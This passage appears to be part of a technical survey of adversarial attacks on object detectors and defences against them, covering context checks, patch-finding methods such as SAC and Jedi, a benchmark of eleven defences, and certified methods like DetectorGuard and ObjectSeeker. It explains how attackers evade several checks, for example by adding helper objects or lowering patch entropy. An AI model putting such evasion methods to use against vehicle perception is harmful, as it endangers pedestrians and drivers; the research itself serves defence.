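All of these tests were digital. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign cannot change the pixels of the junction behind it, so the results for the target box are the closest guide to a physical attack. Even in those tests, the attacker had exact control over every pixel in the box, which a printed pattern does not allow. A physical attacker would also have to keep the context profile normal as the distance, angle and light changed, and *ADC* does not test whether this is possible.

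### Supporting objects help the attack as well

Respecting context can make it easier to attack an unknown object detector, although Yin and colleagues had hoped it would make attacks harder. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) added helper objects to their miscategorisation attack. These are other false labels or false objects that normally occur with the chosen wrong label. For example, to make the detector label a bird as a table, they also made it label a second bird as a chair and detect another, nonexistent chair beside it.

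The helpers in these tests were meant to fool the object detector itself, which uses the surroundings when it scores each box. The tests included no attack detector. Adding helpers raised the success rate on unseen models by more than 10 percentage points on average, and by up to 20. The models included two transformers, DETR and Deformable DETR. The attacker could make two to six attempts per image, adding helpers until one attempt worked. False chairs that make the object detector more likely to report a table should also make a context check less likely to flag that table, so an attacker may have reason to add them even without knowing that a check exists.

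*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested attacks against a simple check that raises an alarm if the list of detected objects contains two classes that never occur together in the training images. In a scene with a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign, an attack that only changes the crosswalk's label to "boat" raises an alarm, because boats and stop signs do not occur together. If the attack also changes the stop sign's label to "water", the list becomes "person, boat, water" and passes.

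The attacker had one attempt per image and never saw the system's output, but the attack still succeeded significantly more often than attacks that ignored context. On VOC, it did about as well on unseen models as an attack in which the attacker had three attempts and saw each result.

This check is much weaker than SCENE-BERT because it accepts any pair of classes that has occurred together even once and ignores where the objects are. Neither this attack nor *ADC* targeted SCENE-BERT, so SCENE-BERT's resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown. But SCENE-BERT also uses only the final list of detections, and an attacker who can change several entries at once has a good chance of producing a plausible list.

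Winter and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that uses an extra network to move the victim object's context information closer to that of the chosen wrong class.

### What a robust attack detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a better check would succeed where these failed.

Tramèr proves that detecting attacks is not much easier than classifying robustly. A robust classifier must give the right label to every slightly perturbed image. A classifier with an attack detector must label the clean image correctly, but it may raise an alarm on a perturbed image instead of labelling it. An attack detector that withstands every perturbation up to a given size could be used to build a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to half that size.

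Suppose the attack detector withstands changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel value. The system labels a clean photograph of a stop sign "stop sign", and for any image within 8 steps of that photograph it either gives the same label or raises an alarm. An attacker now changes the photograph by up to 4 steps. If the system still gives a label, that label is correct. If it raises an alarm, the new classifier searches all images within 4 steps of the attacked one for an image that raises no alarm, and uses that image's label. Such an image always exists, because the clean photograph is one of the candidates. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the clean photograph, so its label is also correct.

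Nobody could run this search in practice. Each of the 1.8 million values in a large photograph could take up to nine levels, and there is no known shortcut for searching the combinations. The classifier is only theoretical, but that is enough to test whether a claim about an attack detector is plausible.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published defences. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One check for CIFAR-10 implied an accuracy of 75% at a perturbation size where the best classifier reached 30%. Feature squeezing, also among the 12, implied 67% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the best classifier reached 54%. Tramèr thinks it much more likely that the designers' tests missed attacks that would have beaten the checks than that the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, because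 most of them had tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the checks.

Certified defences are a useful comparison because their robustness figures are proven. The best certified attack detector handled 37% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a limit of 8 brightness steps, nearly the same as the 39% that the best certified classifier handled correctly at a limit of 4.

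### What the argument leaves open

Tramèr proves that a robust attack detector would be as remarkable as a robust classifier, but not that such detectors are impossible. The classifier in the proof needs unlimited computing time, so fast attack detectors could exist even if fast robust classifiers do not. Tramèr does not rule this out, but points to evidence that robust classifiers need more training data rather than more computing power, and the classifier in the proof needs no extra data.

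The argument also concerns a system that sees only the image. A car with a lidar sensor, which measures distances with laser light, has information that changes to the camera image can't affect. The proof would still apply to the combined system, but the resulting classifier would also have the lidar data, so it would not be surprising if it were more robust than one that sees only the image. The same is true of extra video frames if the attacker can't control them.

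Tramèr's proof covers classifiers, but its steps do not depend on the answer being a single label. They should also work for an object detector's list of objects, provided that "right" has a fixed meaning, such as a correctly labelled box for every real object and no other boxes. Under this strict definition, a detector with an independent 90% chance of getting each of eight objects right gets the whole list right for only 43% of clean images, and the argument covers only those images. A defender can avoid this by asking only whether the system gets one object right, such as the stop sign.

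The lack of comparable results is a bigger obstacle. Tramèr could compare each claim with years of results on robust classifiers. For object detection, Winter and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to compare defences thoroughly, because the studies have so little in common. This makes it harder to recognise an implausible claim about an attack detector for object detection.

The proof does not cover adversarial patches. It relies on distances adding up, so that two changes of 4 steps make a change of at most 8. Patches do not add up this way, since one in the top left corner and another at the bottom right do not form a single patch of twice the size. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches.

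## Finding the adversarial patch in the image

A defender can search the image for the adversarial patch itself, whereas context checks test whether the reported objects make sense together. The patch occupies one area, and its colours differ from those of ordinary paint or cloth because the attacker computed them to change the model's scores. The search works the same way whether the patch hides a person, changes a label or creates a false object. It also covers the whole image, so it can find a patch that is away from the object it affects, as in DPatch.

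Once the search has found a suspicious area, the system can raise an alarm. It can also mask the area with black or the surrounding colours, then rerun the object detector to get a corrected list of objects.

A good score for finding the patch does not guarantee that the model recovers the right output, or vice versa. Suppose a patch covers 10,000 pixels. A mask that covers all of it plus 10,000 pixels of background has an IoU with the patch of 10,000/20,000, or 0.5, and so does a mask that covers half of the patch and nothing else. The first mask removes the patch completely, but it may also cover so much of a person that the object detector still misses them. The second leaves half of the patch in place, which may be enough to fool the model.

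### A network trained to mark patches

In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a segmenter, a network that classifies each pixel as part of a patch or not. Their method, SAC, masks the area the segmenter marks and passes the image to an unchanged object detector.

Liu and colleagues first trained the segmenter on 50,000 images with pasted patches computed to fool Faster R-CNN. They then computed new patches to make the segmenter itself fail, and trained it on those as well. This second stage, called self adversarial training, does not involve the object detector. It also needs no human labelling, because the program that pastes each patch already has its location.

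An attacker may still make the segmenter miss parts of a patch. SAC therefore adds shape completion, which assumes that the patch is a square of one of several sizes, from 25 to 125 pixels a side on COCO. For every possible square, SAC counts the pixels where the square and the segmenter's mask differ, and divides by the square's area. If the result is within a tolerance γ, it masks the entire square.

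For example, the segmenter might mark 8,500 of the 10,000 pixels in a patch of 100 by 100, and 300 pixels outside it. Its output then differs from the true patch by 1,500 + 300 = 1,800 pixels, or 18% of the patch's area. Shape completion starts with a tolerance of 10%, at which no square qualifies, and then tries 37%, at which the true square does. If the missed pixels are spread evenly, squares shifted by up to 11 pixels to one side also qualify, so the final mask covers the patch and a border around it. As long as the difference is within the tolerance, the mask is guaranteed to cover the whole patch. An attacker who disturbs the segmenter's output badly enough can break this guarantee.

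Liu and colleagues measured recovery as mAP on 1,000 COCO images, each with one 100-by-100-pixel patch at a random position. In the adaptive test, the attacker computed the patch against the defence and the object detector together.

| Defence | No patch | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Training the object detector on attacked images | 40.2% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
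| JPEG compression | 45.6% | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing the whole image | 46.0% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Smoothing areas with abrupt changes (LGS) | 42.7% | 35.2% | 15.9% |
| SAC | 49.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |

The three filters helped until the attacker took them into account. SAC lost only one point, and most of its resistance came from self adversarial training. With the segmenter alone, mAP under the adaptive attack was 18.7%. Self adversarial training raised it to 40.5%, and shape completion added the last 3.5 points.

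The attack in these tests increased the object detector's total error, so it hid real objects and created false ones in the same image. The results therefore don't show how well SAC handles miscategorisation, hiding or appearing attacks individually.

A smaller test on printed patches comes closer to an appearing attack. Liu and colleagues trained a segmenter on the 873 APRICOT photographs and tested it on another 138, which show six other patches. They counted an attack as successful if the object detector reported the patch's target object on the patch. SAC reduced the success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3. This is weak evidence, because the patches rarely worked even without a defence. Their makers had computed them on other models.

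### Local entropy

The segmenter has to learn from examples what patches look like. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, instead used a general property of patches. They argue that a patch has to pack a lot of information into a small area to fool a model on many different images, which makes its pixels hard to predict. Shannon entropy measures this unpredictability:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

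Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in a small window with value i, and H is in bits. If every pixel has the same value, H is 0. With 256 brightness levels, the maximum is 8.

Tarchoun and colleagues compared windows of 50 by 50 pixels and found that the average entropy of patches was at least about 30% higher than that of natural images. The windows below are invented and have only 16 pixels each, to make the calculation easier to follow. Their maximum entropy is 4 bits.

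| Window | Pixel values | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | one value 14 times, another twice | 0.54 bits |
| Brick wall | eight values, twice each | 3.00 bits |
| Flowered shirt | eight values once, four values twice | 3.50 bits |
| Adversarial patch | 16 different values | 4.00 bits |

For the brick wall, each value has a share of 1/8, and log₂(1/8) is −3, so H = 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits.

Jedi slides its window across the image and keeps the areas above a threshold:

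threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂) · σ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from clean images. The weight w₁ sets how cautious the system is, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to the current image, since a forest has higher entropy than an empty corridor. If μ is 2.0 bits, σ is 0.8 and the weights add up to 1.5, the threshold is 3.2 bits. Jedi would then flag the patch, but also the flowered shirt by mistake. Raising the weights to a total of 2 gives a threshold of 3.6 bits. Jedi would then flag the patch and not the shirt, but it would miss a patch with slightly lower entropy.

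Entropy depends on how many pixels have each value, not on where they are. A sharp black-and-white checkerboard has an entropy of 1 bit, however fine the pattern, while a softly shaded fabric can have much higher entropy.

The remaining areas are often fragments of the patch, mixed with naturally busy spots such as edges. Jedi drops the scattered areas, and a small auto-encoder trained on the shapes and likely positions of patches expands the rest into a full mask. Jedi then fills the masked area with colours from its surroundings.

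Tarchoun and colleagues measured how often Jedi found the patch and how much of the object detector's lost average precision (AP, the equivalent of mAP for one class) it recovered. They counted a patch as found if the mask's IoU with it exceeded 0.5. On CASIA, a set of indoor images of people walking, Jedi found 93% of patches. A patch that hides people lowered the detector's AP from 91.5% to 39.6%, and Jedi raised it to 88.2%. On INRIA, a set of outdoor photographs of people, the AP fell from 53.2% to 12.2%, and Jedi raised it to only 28.0%. Jedi recovered 94% of the lost AP indoors and 39% outdoors, where the surroundings are much busier.

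Jedi also had trouble locating natural-looking patches, which attackers make with an image generator to resemble, say, a dog. It found 39% of these on INRIA, while LGS found 73%. The 90% average in the paper's summary omits this result and matches the mean of the other three localisation results. Tarchoun and colleagues nevertheless report that Jedi undid the effect of natural-looking patches about as well as that of ordinary ones, and better than LGS did.

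An attacker who knows about Jedi can try to make a patch with low entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues did this by repeatedly replacing one colour in the patch with the most similar remaining one. The patches partly escaped Jedi, but their success rate fell from 64% to 8%. This supports the idea that effective patches need high entropy, but the test used an image classifier, and a better search than merging colours one at a time might find low-entropy patches that still work.

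Jedi corrects the output without raising an alarm. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version that runs the model before and after masking and raises an alarm if the two outputs differ. This avoids an alarm when Jedi masks a harmless patch of gravel. With an object detector, which outputs boxes and scores, the rule would need some tolerance, because filling in any part of an image may shift a box by a pixel.

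Edges can signal a patch, much as entropy can, because patches contain a lot of fine detail. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) searched for areas dense with edges and reached an IoU of over 88% on images with patches from APRICOT and COCO. This measures how accurately the patches were located, not how well detection recovers afterwards.

### Treating the patch as an object

An object detector already finds and labels things in images, so a defender can train one to find patches. Ad-YOLO (Ji et al., 2021) adds a "patch" class to YOLOv2. It learns from images of people with patches to detect both the person and the patch, so a single run flags the attack and produces a corrected list of objects.

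Having the object detector find patches as well as objects takes almost no extra time, but the defender has to retrain it. One network is then responsible for both tasks, so an attacker who lowers the scores of the "person" candidates can add the "patch" candidates to the same objective and try to suppress both.

NAPGuard, published in 2024, uses a separate detection model to search for patches, focusing on natural-looking ones. It argues that the fine detail in these patches is too similar to the surroundings to be useful for finding them, so it trains the model to respond to the patterns that make a patch harmful, even if the patch looks like an ordinary picture. As with SAC, masking the area it finds leaves the object detector unchanged.

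### Eleven defences on the same patches

The designers of these methods tested them on different patches and models, so their figures don't show which works best. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods to compute 94 patches on 11 object detectors, and added the patches to test photographs from INRIA and COCO, which gave 94,000 images. The attackers had full access to the detectors, which were SSD, CenterNet, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, the transformer-based Deformable DETR and five versions of YOLO up to YOLOv7.

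The benchmark covers hiding and appearing attacks, but its main rankings are for attacks that hide people. It measures how well detection recovers using the AP for people and the attack's remaining success rate. It measures how well the patch is located using the IoU between the mask and the patch, and also records the time per image.

Nine of the defences are empirical, meaning that only tests support them. The table gives the AP for people after each defence, averaged over all patches and object detectors, and the worst AP for any combination of patch and detector.

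| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP | Worst AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | areas unlike clean images, using a generative model | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | areas that do not belong with their surroundings, using a large segmentation model | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | patches, using a separate detection model | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Ad-YOLO | a "patch" class | 63.1% | 26.6% |
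| SAC | patch pixels, using a segmenter | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | high local entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | areas unlike clean images, using a diffusion model | 56.2% | 12.0% |
| None | – | 30.7% | – |

The first three have nearly the same mean. NutNet has the best worst-case result and takes about 0.07 seconds per image, while PAD takes about 30 seconds, which is too slow for a car. Eight of the nine defences did worst on Deformable DETR, the only transformer in the test. Without a defence, Deformable DETR's AP for people was 4.6%.

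A defence can also make a detector perform worse against patches. Without a defence, YOLOv7 resisted them fairly well, with an AP of 65.1%. NutNet reduced this slightly to 63.7%, and DIFFender reduced it to 56.5%.

NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other method, but the attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a defence by the object detector's output instead of by how accurately it locates patches. That is right for a system that has to keep working, but one that only raises an alarm should be judged by whether it finds the patch at all and how often it flags clean images.

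The defences found large patches more easily than small ones, but recovered less of the accuracy lost to them, because a large patch and the mask that replaces it both cover more of the person.

The other two defences in the benchmark, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, meaning their designers have proved guarantees that hold under strict limits on the patch. When Zheng and colleagues put one patch in each image, these two reached an AP of 69% to 71%, while NutNet and NAPGuard reached 86% to 87%. With three patches per image, NutNet and NAPGuard still reached 81% to 83%.

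Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five levels of light and from many angles. Attacks weakened with distance, unlike most of the hiding attacks on stop signs. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch straight on, where the AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD did worse than several methods it had beaten on image files, because it often mistook people for patches and masked them. The test had 540 frames, or 18 per patch, to cover 15 combinations of distance and light as well as the different angles, so it shows broad trends better than it ranks the defences.

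### Why natural-looking patches get through

Most defences in the benchmark recovered little AP against natural-looking patches. The table shows the AP gain, in percentage points, from four of the defences against one ordinary patch and two natural-looking ones.

| Patch | AP without defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (ordinary) | 36.6% | +12.2 | +37.0 | +42.6 | +31.5 |
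| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5% | 0.0 | +9.7 | +7.8 | +7.0 |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71.2% | +0.2 | +13.4 | +2.8 | +10.1 |

The small gains make the defences look worse than they are, because the natural-looking patches did much less damage and left less to recover. But some defences did fail to find these patches. The overlap between SAC's masks and the patches, pooled over all images, was 21% for T-SEA and below 2% for both natural-looking patches. NAPGuard's overlap fell from 77% for T-SEA to 11% for GNAP and 35% for DM-NAP, although it was designed for natural-looking patches.

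Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences fail on natural-looking patches because these are unlike the patches in the defences' training data. Earlier researchers attributed the failure to fine detail, which they thought resembled the surroundings more closely in natural-looking patches than in ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues found hardly any difference in fine detail between the two kinds. They then compared the patches using a standard measure of how far apart two collections of images are in a network's features. The ordinary patches were close to one another, and the natural-looking ones were further away.

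If that is right, training on more varied patches should help, and it did. Retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on 60% of the benchmark raised their AP by an average of 15 points across seven types of patch, two of which were not in the training data. SAC's AP against AdvCloak, one of the two new types, rose from 4% to 71%, which raised the average. The median gain over the 21 combinations of method and patch type was 8 points. Ad-YOLO gained only 4 points against AdvCloak and ended at 22%, so the broader training set did not reliably prepare it for a new patch.

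### Adaptive attacks in the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues also computed patches with full knowledge of each defence, and concluded that such attacks can get past most of them. They found SAC easy to bypass, which contradicts the test by Liu and colleagues, in which an adaptive attack lowered SAC's performance by one percentage point. Liu and colleagues had tried several adaptive attacks and reported the strongest they found, so the measured robustness of a defence depends heavily on who designs the attack.

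LGS also failed, because an attacker can optimise the patch to be smoother. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, which uses random numbers when it processes the image. PAD was barely affected. Zheng and colleagues explain that its segmentation model is so complex that an attacker can't easily compute useful gradients through it.

Complexity and randomness are poor reasons to trust a defence, because they make an attack harder to compute but don't prove that no successful patch exists. The randomised check that Carlini and Wagner tested held up fairly well against their first adaptive attack but not against their second.

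There is a more convincing reason why Jedi and Zmask resisted. To evade them, an attacker has to lower the patch's entropy or its effect inside the network, and either change also weakens the attack. But they are among the least effective defences against ordinary patches. None of the nine combines a high AP, practical speed and good resistance to attackers who know how it works. NutNet is not resistant enough, PAD is too slow, and Jedi and Zmask have too low an AP.

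### New patches and repeated rounds

Two studies from 2026 test defences against patches they were not trained on. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers to decide whether an image contains a patch, using features from two standard networks. When the training and test images contained the same patch, the best combination of features and classifier was right 99% of the time. When they trained on one of their ten patches and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 80% on COCO images and 77% on ImageNet. Ordinary image noise, which every camera produces, lowered it by a further five or six points.

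Training on a single patch is an unusually hard condition, and a real defender would use many. The choice of training patch also mattered, since the best one gave 86% accuracy on COCO. But a developer who tested only on familiar patches would see 99% accuracy, which Kumar and Agarwal warn gives a false sense of security. Their system labels the whole image without locating the patch. The patches were originally designed to fool image classifiers and lowered the mAP of the five object detectors tested by only about three to four points, so this study is about recognising patches rather than stopping effective attacks on object detectors.

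In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) computed a patch that hides people from YOLOv10, trained the model on images with that patch, computed a new patch against the improved model, and repeated this for several rounds. Their defence relies on this training and does not search for patches, but SAC's self adversarial training follows the same principle.

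Without patches, the original model had an AP of 0.59 for people. Plain grey squares in place of patches lowered this to 0.52 by covering part of a person. In the simplest version, which added one new patch per round and trained on that patch alone, adversarial patches lowered the AP by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at worst. Every retrained model did better than the original against the first patch, but later patches did more damage than the first.

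When Bayer and colleagues trained each round's model only on that round's three new patches, it did worse against the previous round's patches than the previous model had. Training on all earlier patches as well fixed this, but accuracy still never returned to the level with grey squares. Patches from later rounds also tended to work better on 21 other YOLO models that had no such training, but only when the defender had kept the old patches in training, and the trend was uneven.

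Each patch took about 3.5 hours to compute on one graphics card, so the experiment stopped after a few rounds. It is still unknown whether more rounds would eventually make the model resist new patches, or whether new patches would continue to exploit new weaknesses.

### Which of the three attacks the tests cover

| Source | Attacks tested | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | mixed errors, and false objects in 138 photographs | recovery |
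| Tarchoun and colleagues | hiding people, and wrong labels from image classifiers | finding and recovery |
| Bunzel and colleagues | images with patches, whatever their effect | finding |
| Zheng and colleagues | mainly hiding people, also appearing | finding and recovery |
| Kumar and Agarwal | patches designed for image classifiers | whether an image contains a patch |
| Bayer and colleagues | hiding people | accuracy after retraining |

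Most of the evidence concerns hiding people, partly because people are the most common target. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list 33 physical attacks on object detectors, of which 16 target people, 7 road signs and 4 vehicles. A person can wear a patch, and the two datasets used most for this work, INRIA and COCO, contain many people. None of the studies in the table gives separate results for miscategorisation, where the detector gives a real object the wrong label.

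The type of attack should matter little for finding a patch, but a good deal for recovering the correct detection once the patch is masked. If a patch creates a false car, masking it removes the false detection, and nothing behind the patch needs recovering. If a patch hides a person, the object detector has to recognise the person from what the mask leaves visible. A patch that makes the detector misread a speed limit sign is the hardest case, because the mask may cover the digits, and the detector could then report a sign but not its limit.

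The search may still miss an appearing attack if the patch is too small or too large in the image. With a 60-degree field of view and an image 500 pixels wide, the 60-centimetre poster of Zhao and colleagues spans about 52 pixels at 5 metres but only 10 at 25 metres. The smallest square that SAC's shape completion uses is 25 pixels wide. A 3-metre-wide billboard seen from 10 metres spans 130 pixels, which is wider than the largest square. For patches outside this range, SAC can still mask whatever its segmenter marks, but the mask is no longer guaranteed to cover the whole patch.

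An attacker can also make the poster look more like the object it imitates. Zheng and colleagues describe the patches used in appearing attacks as disguised to resemble normal objects. In the extreme case, the attacker prints a photograph of a stop sign, which contains no computed adversarial pattern to find.

Perturbations that cover the whole image, such as TOG, have no boundary and no area that stands out. They raise the entropy slightly everywhere instead of a lot in one place, and Jedi's threshold partly adjusts to the whole image. Liu and colleagues saw a related effect when they limited how much the pixels inside a patch could change. SAC still helped, but it became less effective as the patches became less visible.

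### Clothing, signs and adverts

Patterned clothes, road signs and adverts share many features with patches, including sharp edges, strong colours and a lot of detail in a small area. Some are also flat and printed, like patches. A search that flags such things too readily will mask real objects or raise frequent false alarms.

SAC left the mAP on clean COCO images unchanged at 49.0%, so its masks rarely damaged the output. But mAP doesn't measure how often SAC masked something by mistake. A mask over a poster on an empty wall wouldn't change the mAP, but it would be a false alarm if the system treated every mask as a sign of attack. Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi spoiled 2.8% of correct predictions on ImageNet, but they measured this on images where a patch had failed to fool the model, not on clean ones.

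Because attacks are rare, even a low error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Raising an alarm only when masking changes the object detector's output, as in *SpaNN*'s version of Jedi, removes some of the false alarms. If the search masks a flowered shirt and the object detector still reports the person, there is no alarm. But masking a real road sign removes it from the output, just as masking a false sign on an attacker's poster would, so it still raises a false alarm. The same happens with an advert that shows a life-size person, if the object detector had reported that person. The comparison shows that the masked area affected the output, but not whether someone designed it to deceive.

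## Detecting that an object has been hidden

When an attack hides a pedestrian, the object detector outputs no detection of them to check, so a defence needs other evidence that someone is there. SCEME gets this evidence from Faster R-CNN's region proposals, which explains its high scores against ordinary hiding attacks, but one-stage models don't produce region proposals. Searching the image for an adversarial patch works with any model, but finding a patch doesn't show whether it has hidden anything.

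### DetectorGuard: objects that no box explains

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs a second network alongside the object detector. This network only has to find where objects are, without naming them or drawing exact boxes.

The second network turns a 416 by 416 pixel photograph into a 48 by 48 grid of features. An 8 by 8 window slides over the grid, and at each position a classifier computes a score for every object class and for "background". A location's total for each class is the sum of that class's scores from all the windows that contain the location. If the highest total among the object classes is above a threshold, the location gets a 1, otherwise a 0. The resulting grid of ones and zeros is the objectness map.

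DetectorGuard then compares the map with the object detector's list of boxes by erasing the part of the map that each box covers. If a dense cluster of ones remains, no box covers the objectness there, so DetectorGuard raises an alarm. Otherwise, it returns the list unchanged.

DetectorGuard does not raise an alarm when the object detector reports a box where the map shows nothing. Classifiers built to withstand patches are inaccurate, and the best one at the time lost more than 20% of its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, but DetectorGuard tolerates most of their mistakes. If the map misses a car, the object detector still reports it. Confusing a bicycle with a motorbike does no harm either, because the map discards the class. On a clean image, the only harmful mistake is marking background as an object, and the threshold and the clustering step remove most of these errors.

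### Why a patch can change only part of the map

In ResNet-50, a common network, each feature depends on an area of up to 483 by 483 pixels, so a small patch can affect most of the features. Xiang and Mittal used BagNet-33, in which each feature depends on only 33 by 33 pixels. If a patch is p pixels wide, a feature covers r pixels and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, the patch can change at most

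⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, with r = 33 and s = 8, this gives 64/8 = 8. The patch can therefore change 8 × 8 = 64 of the 2,304 features, or 2.8%. Those 64 features appear in at most 15 × 15 = 225 of the 1,681 windows, and the other windows give the same scores as on the clean image.

DetectorGuard also clips the score that each feature contributes for each class, replacing negative scores with zero. Without clipping, a patch could produce a "person" score negative enough to cancel the evidence from all the unaffected features in the window. With clipping, an attacker can at most reduce the contribution of the 64 features to zero. A high score for "background" doesn't help the attacker, because the map uses only the totals for object classes.

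A small example with a grid of four rows and six columns of features shows how the proof works. A car fills rows 3 and 4 of columns 1 and 2, with a score of 6 per feature. A pedestrian fills all four rows of columns 5 and 6, with a score of 5 per feature, and everything else scores 0. Each window covers 2 by 2 features. To keep the arithmetic short, the example applies the threshold directly to each window's total score and marks windows that total 9 or more. An alarm requires at least three adjacent marked windows that no reported box explains.

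The attacker hides the pedestrian with a patch that covers the two features in row 2, columns 5 and 6. The table gives each window's total, followed by the worst-case total if the patch can lower it.

| Window | Columns 1–2 | Columns 2–3 | Columns 3–4 | Columns 4–5 | Columns 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 → 5 | 20 → 10 |
| Rows 2–3 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 10 → 5 | 20 → 10 |
| Rows 3–4 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

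The car's box accounts for the three marked windows on the left. On the right, four marked windows remain even in the worst case, and they touch, so the alarm goes off whatever the attacker prints on the patch. At least four also remain if the patch is moved elsewhere, so the proof covers this pedestrian against any patch of that size.

A patch twice as tall, covering rows 2 and 3, leaves only two marked windows on the right, one at the top and one at the bottom. They don't touch, so the proof fails. An attack may still not exist, because the attacker would have to find a pattern that both achieves the worst case and fools the object detector.

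### How many objects the proof covers

Certified recall is the share of all real objects that the proof covers. DetectorGuard's proof covers an object if the object detector finds it on the clean image and, for every allowed patch position, the system is certain to report at least part of it or raise an alarm. The proof holds against attackers who know everything about the defence.

Xiang and Mittal calculated certified recall separately for patches over the object, near it and far from it. The table gives their results with YOLOv4 and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which covers 0.6% of a square image. KITTI is a collection of photographs taken from a car.

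| Dataset | AP without and with DetectorGuard | Clean images that raise an alarm | Certified, far | Certified, near | Certified, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 92.9%, 92.4% | 4.0% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| COCO | 73.6%, 73.4% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI | 93.1%, 92.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

DetectorGuard hardly affects accuracy on clean images, but its certified recall is low, even for far patches. A patch counts as far if it is at least eight steps from the object. Each location in the map depends only on features up to seven steps away, so a far patch cannot change the map inside the object's box and cannot be the reason for the low recall. With a simulated object detector that finds every object on clean images, certified recall on VOC was only 28.6% for far patches, so the map has a usable cluster for fewer than a third of the objects even without an attack.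 In a test that supports this, certified recall was 27.3% with either one far patch or two.

Lowering the threshold would mark more objects but also raise more false alarms, some of which may be useful. On VOC, the false alarm rate was 0.9% for the simulated detector and 4.0% for YOLOv4 at a setting where it finds 80% of the objects. The extra alarms probably point to real objects that YOLOv4 missed without any attack. They still count as false alarms, and the rate is high for video. At 25 frames per second, a false alarm in 1.7% of frames means one every two or three seconds, although in practice they would cluster in similar frames.

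DetectorGuard takes 54.2 milliseconds per VOC image if the two networks run in parallel on separate graphics cards, compared with 54.0 for YOLOv4 alone. On a single card, it takes about twice as long as YOLOv4.

### ObjectSeeker: running the detector on parts of the image

DetectorGuard's weak point is its classifier, so *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does without one. It runs an ordinary object detector on 120 partly masked copies of the image. To make these copies, it draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced, and masks first one side of each line and then the other. In some copies the mask covers the whole patch, so the attacker has no influence on the detector's output for those copies.

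Suppose a pedestrian stands between rows 200 and 500 of an image 600 pixels high, with a patch on the chest between rows 270 and 330. One of the horizontal lines is at row 340. The copy that masks everything above this line contains no patch and still shows the lower 160 of the pedestrian's 300 rows. If the object detector recognises a person from that part, the attack has failed.

On a clean image, the copies produce dozens of partial boxes for the same pedestrian. To remove them, the method also runs the object detector on the unmasked image and drops any partial box that has more than 60% of its area inside a box of the same class from that run. It then groups the remaining partial boxes that overlap heavily and replaces each group with one box that covers them all. When an attack hides the pedestrian, the unmasked image produces no full box around them, so the partial boxes remain and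 the pedestrian returns to the list.

An attacker who knows this could try to have the partial boxes removed, by making the object detector report a false "person" box on the unmasked image. To remove a partial box m, the false box must cover more than 60% of it, and so it usually covers part of the pedestrian too. If g is the pedestrian's true box, the share of g that some box in the final list covers is more than

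(0.6 × area of m − area of m outside g) / area of g

In the example, m covers 160 of the 300 rows and lies entirely inside g, so the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 160/300 = 0.32. If a fifth of m lay outside g, the share would be (96 − 32)/300 = 0.21. Xiang and colleagues count any share above zero as a success in their main results, so a box around the pedestrian's feet is enough.

### The two guarantees compared

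DetectorGuard guarantees that the system either reports part of the object or raises an alarm. It doesn't protect the class, because a box of any class over the object is enough to prevent the alarm. An attacker could therefore make the object detector report one large false car in front of a pedestrian without violating the guarantee. ObjectSeeker guarantees a box of the right class and never raises an alarm. Xiang and colleagues note that it could raise an alarm instead of merging the partial boxes, without lowering certified recall. Partial boxes wrongly kept on clean images would then cause false alarms.

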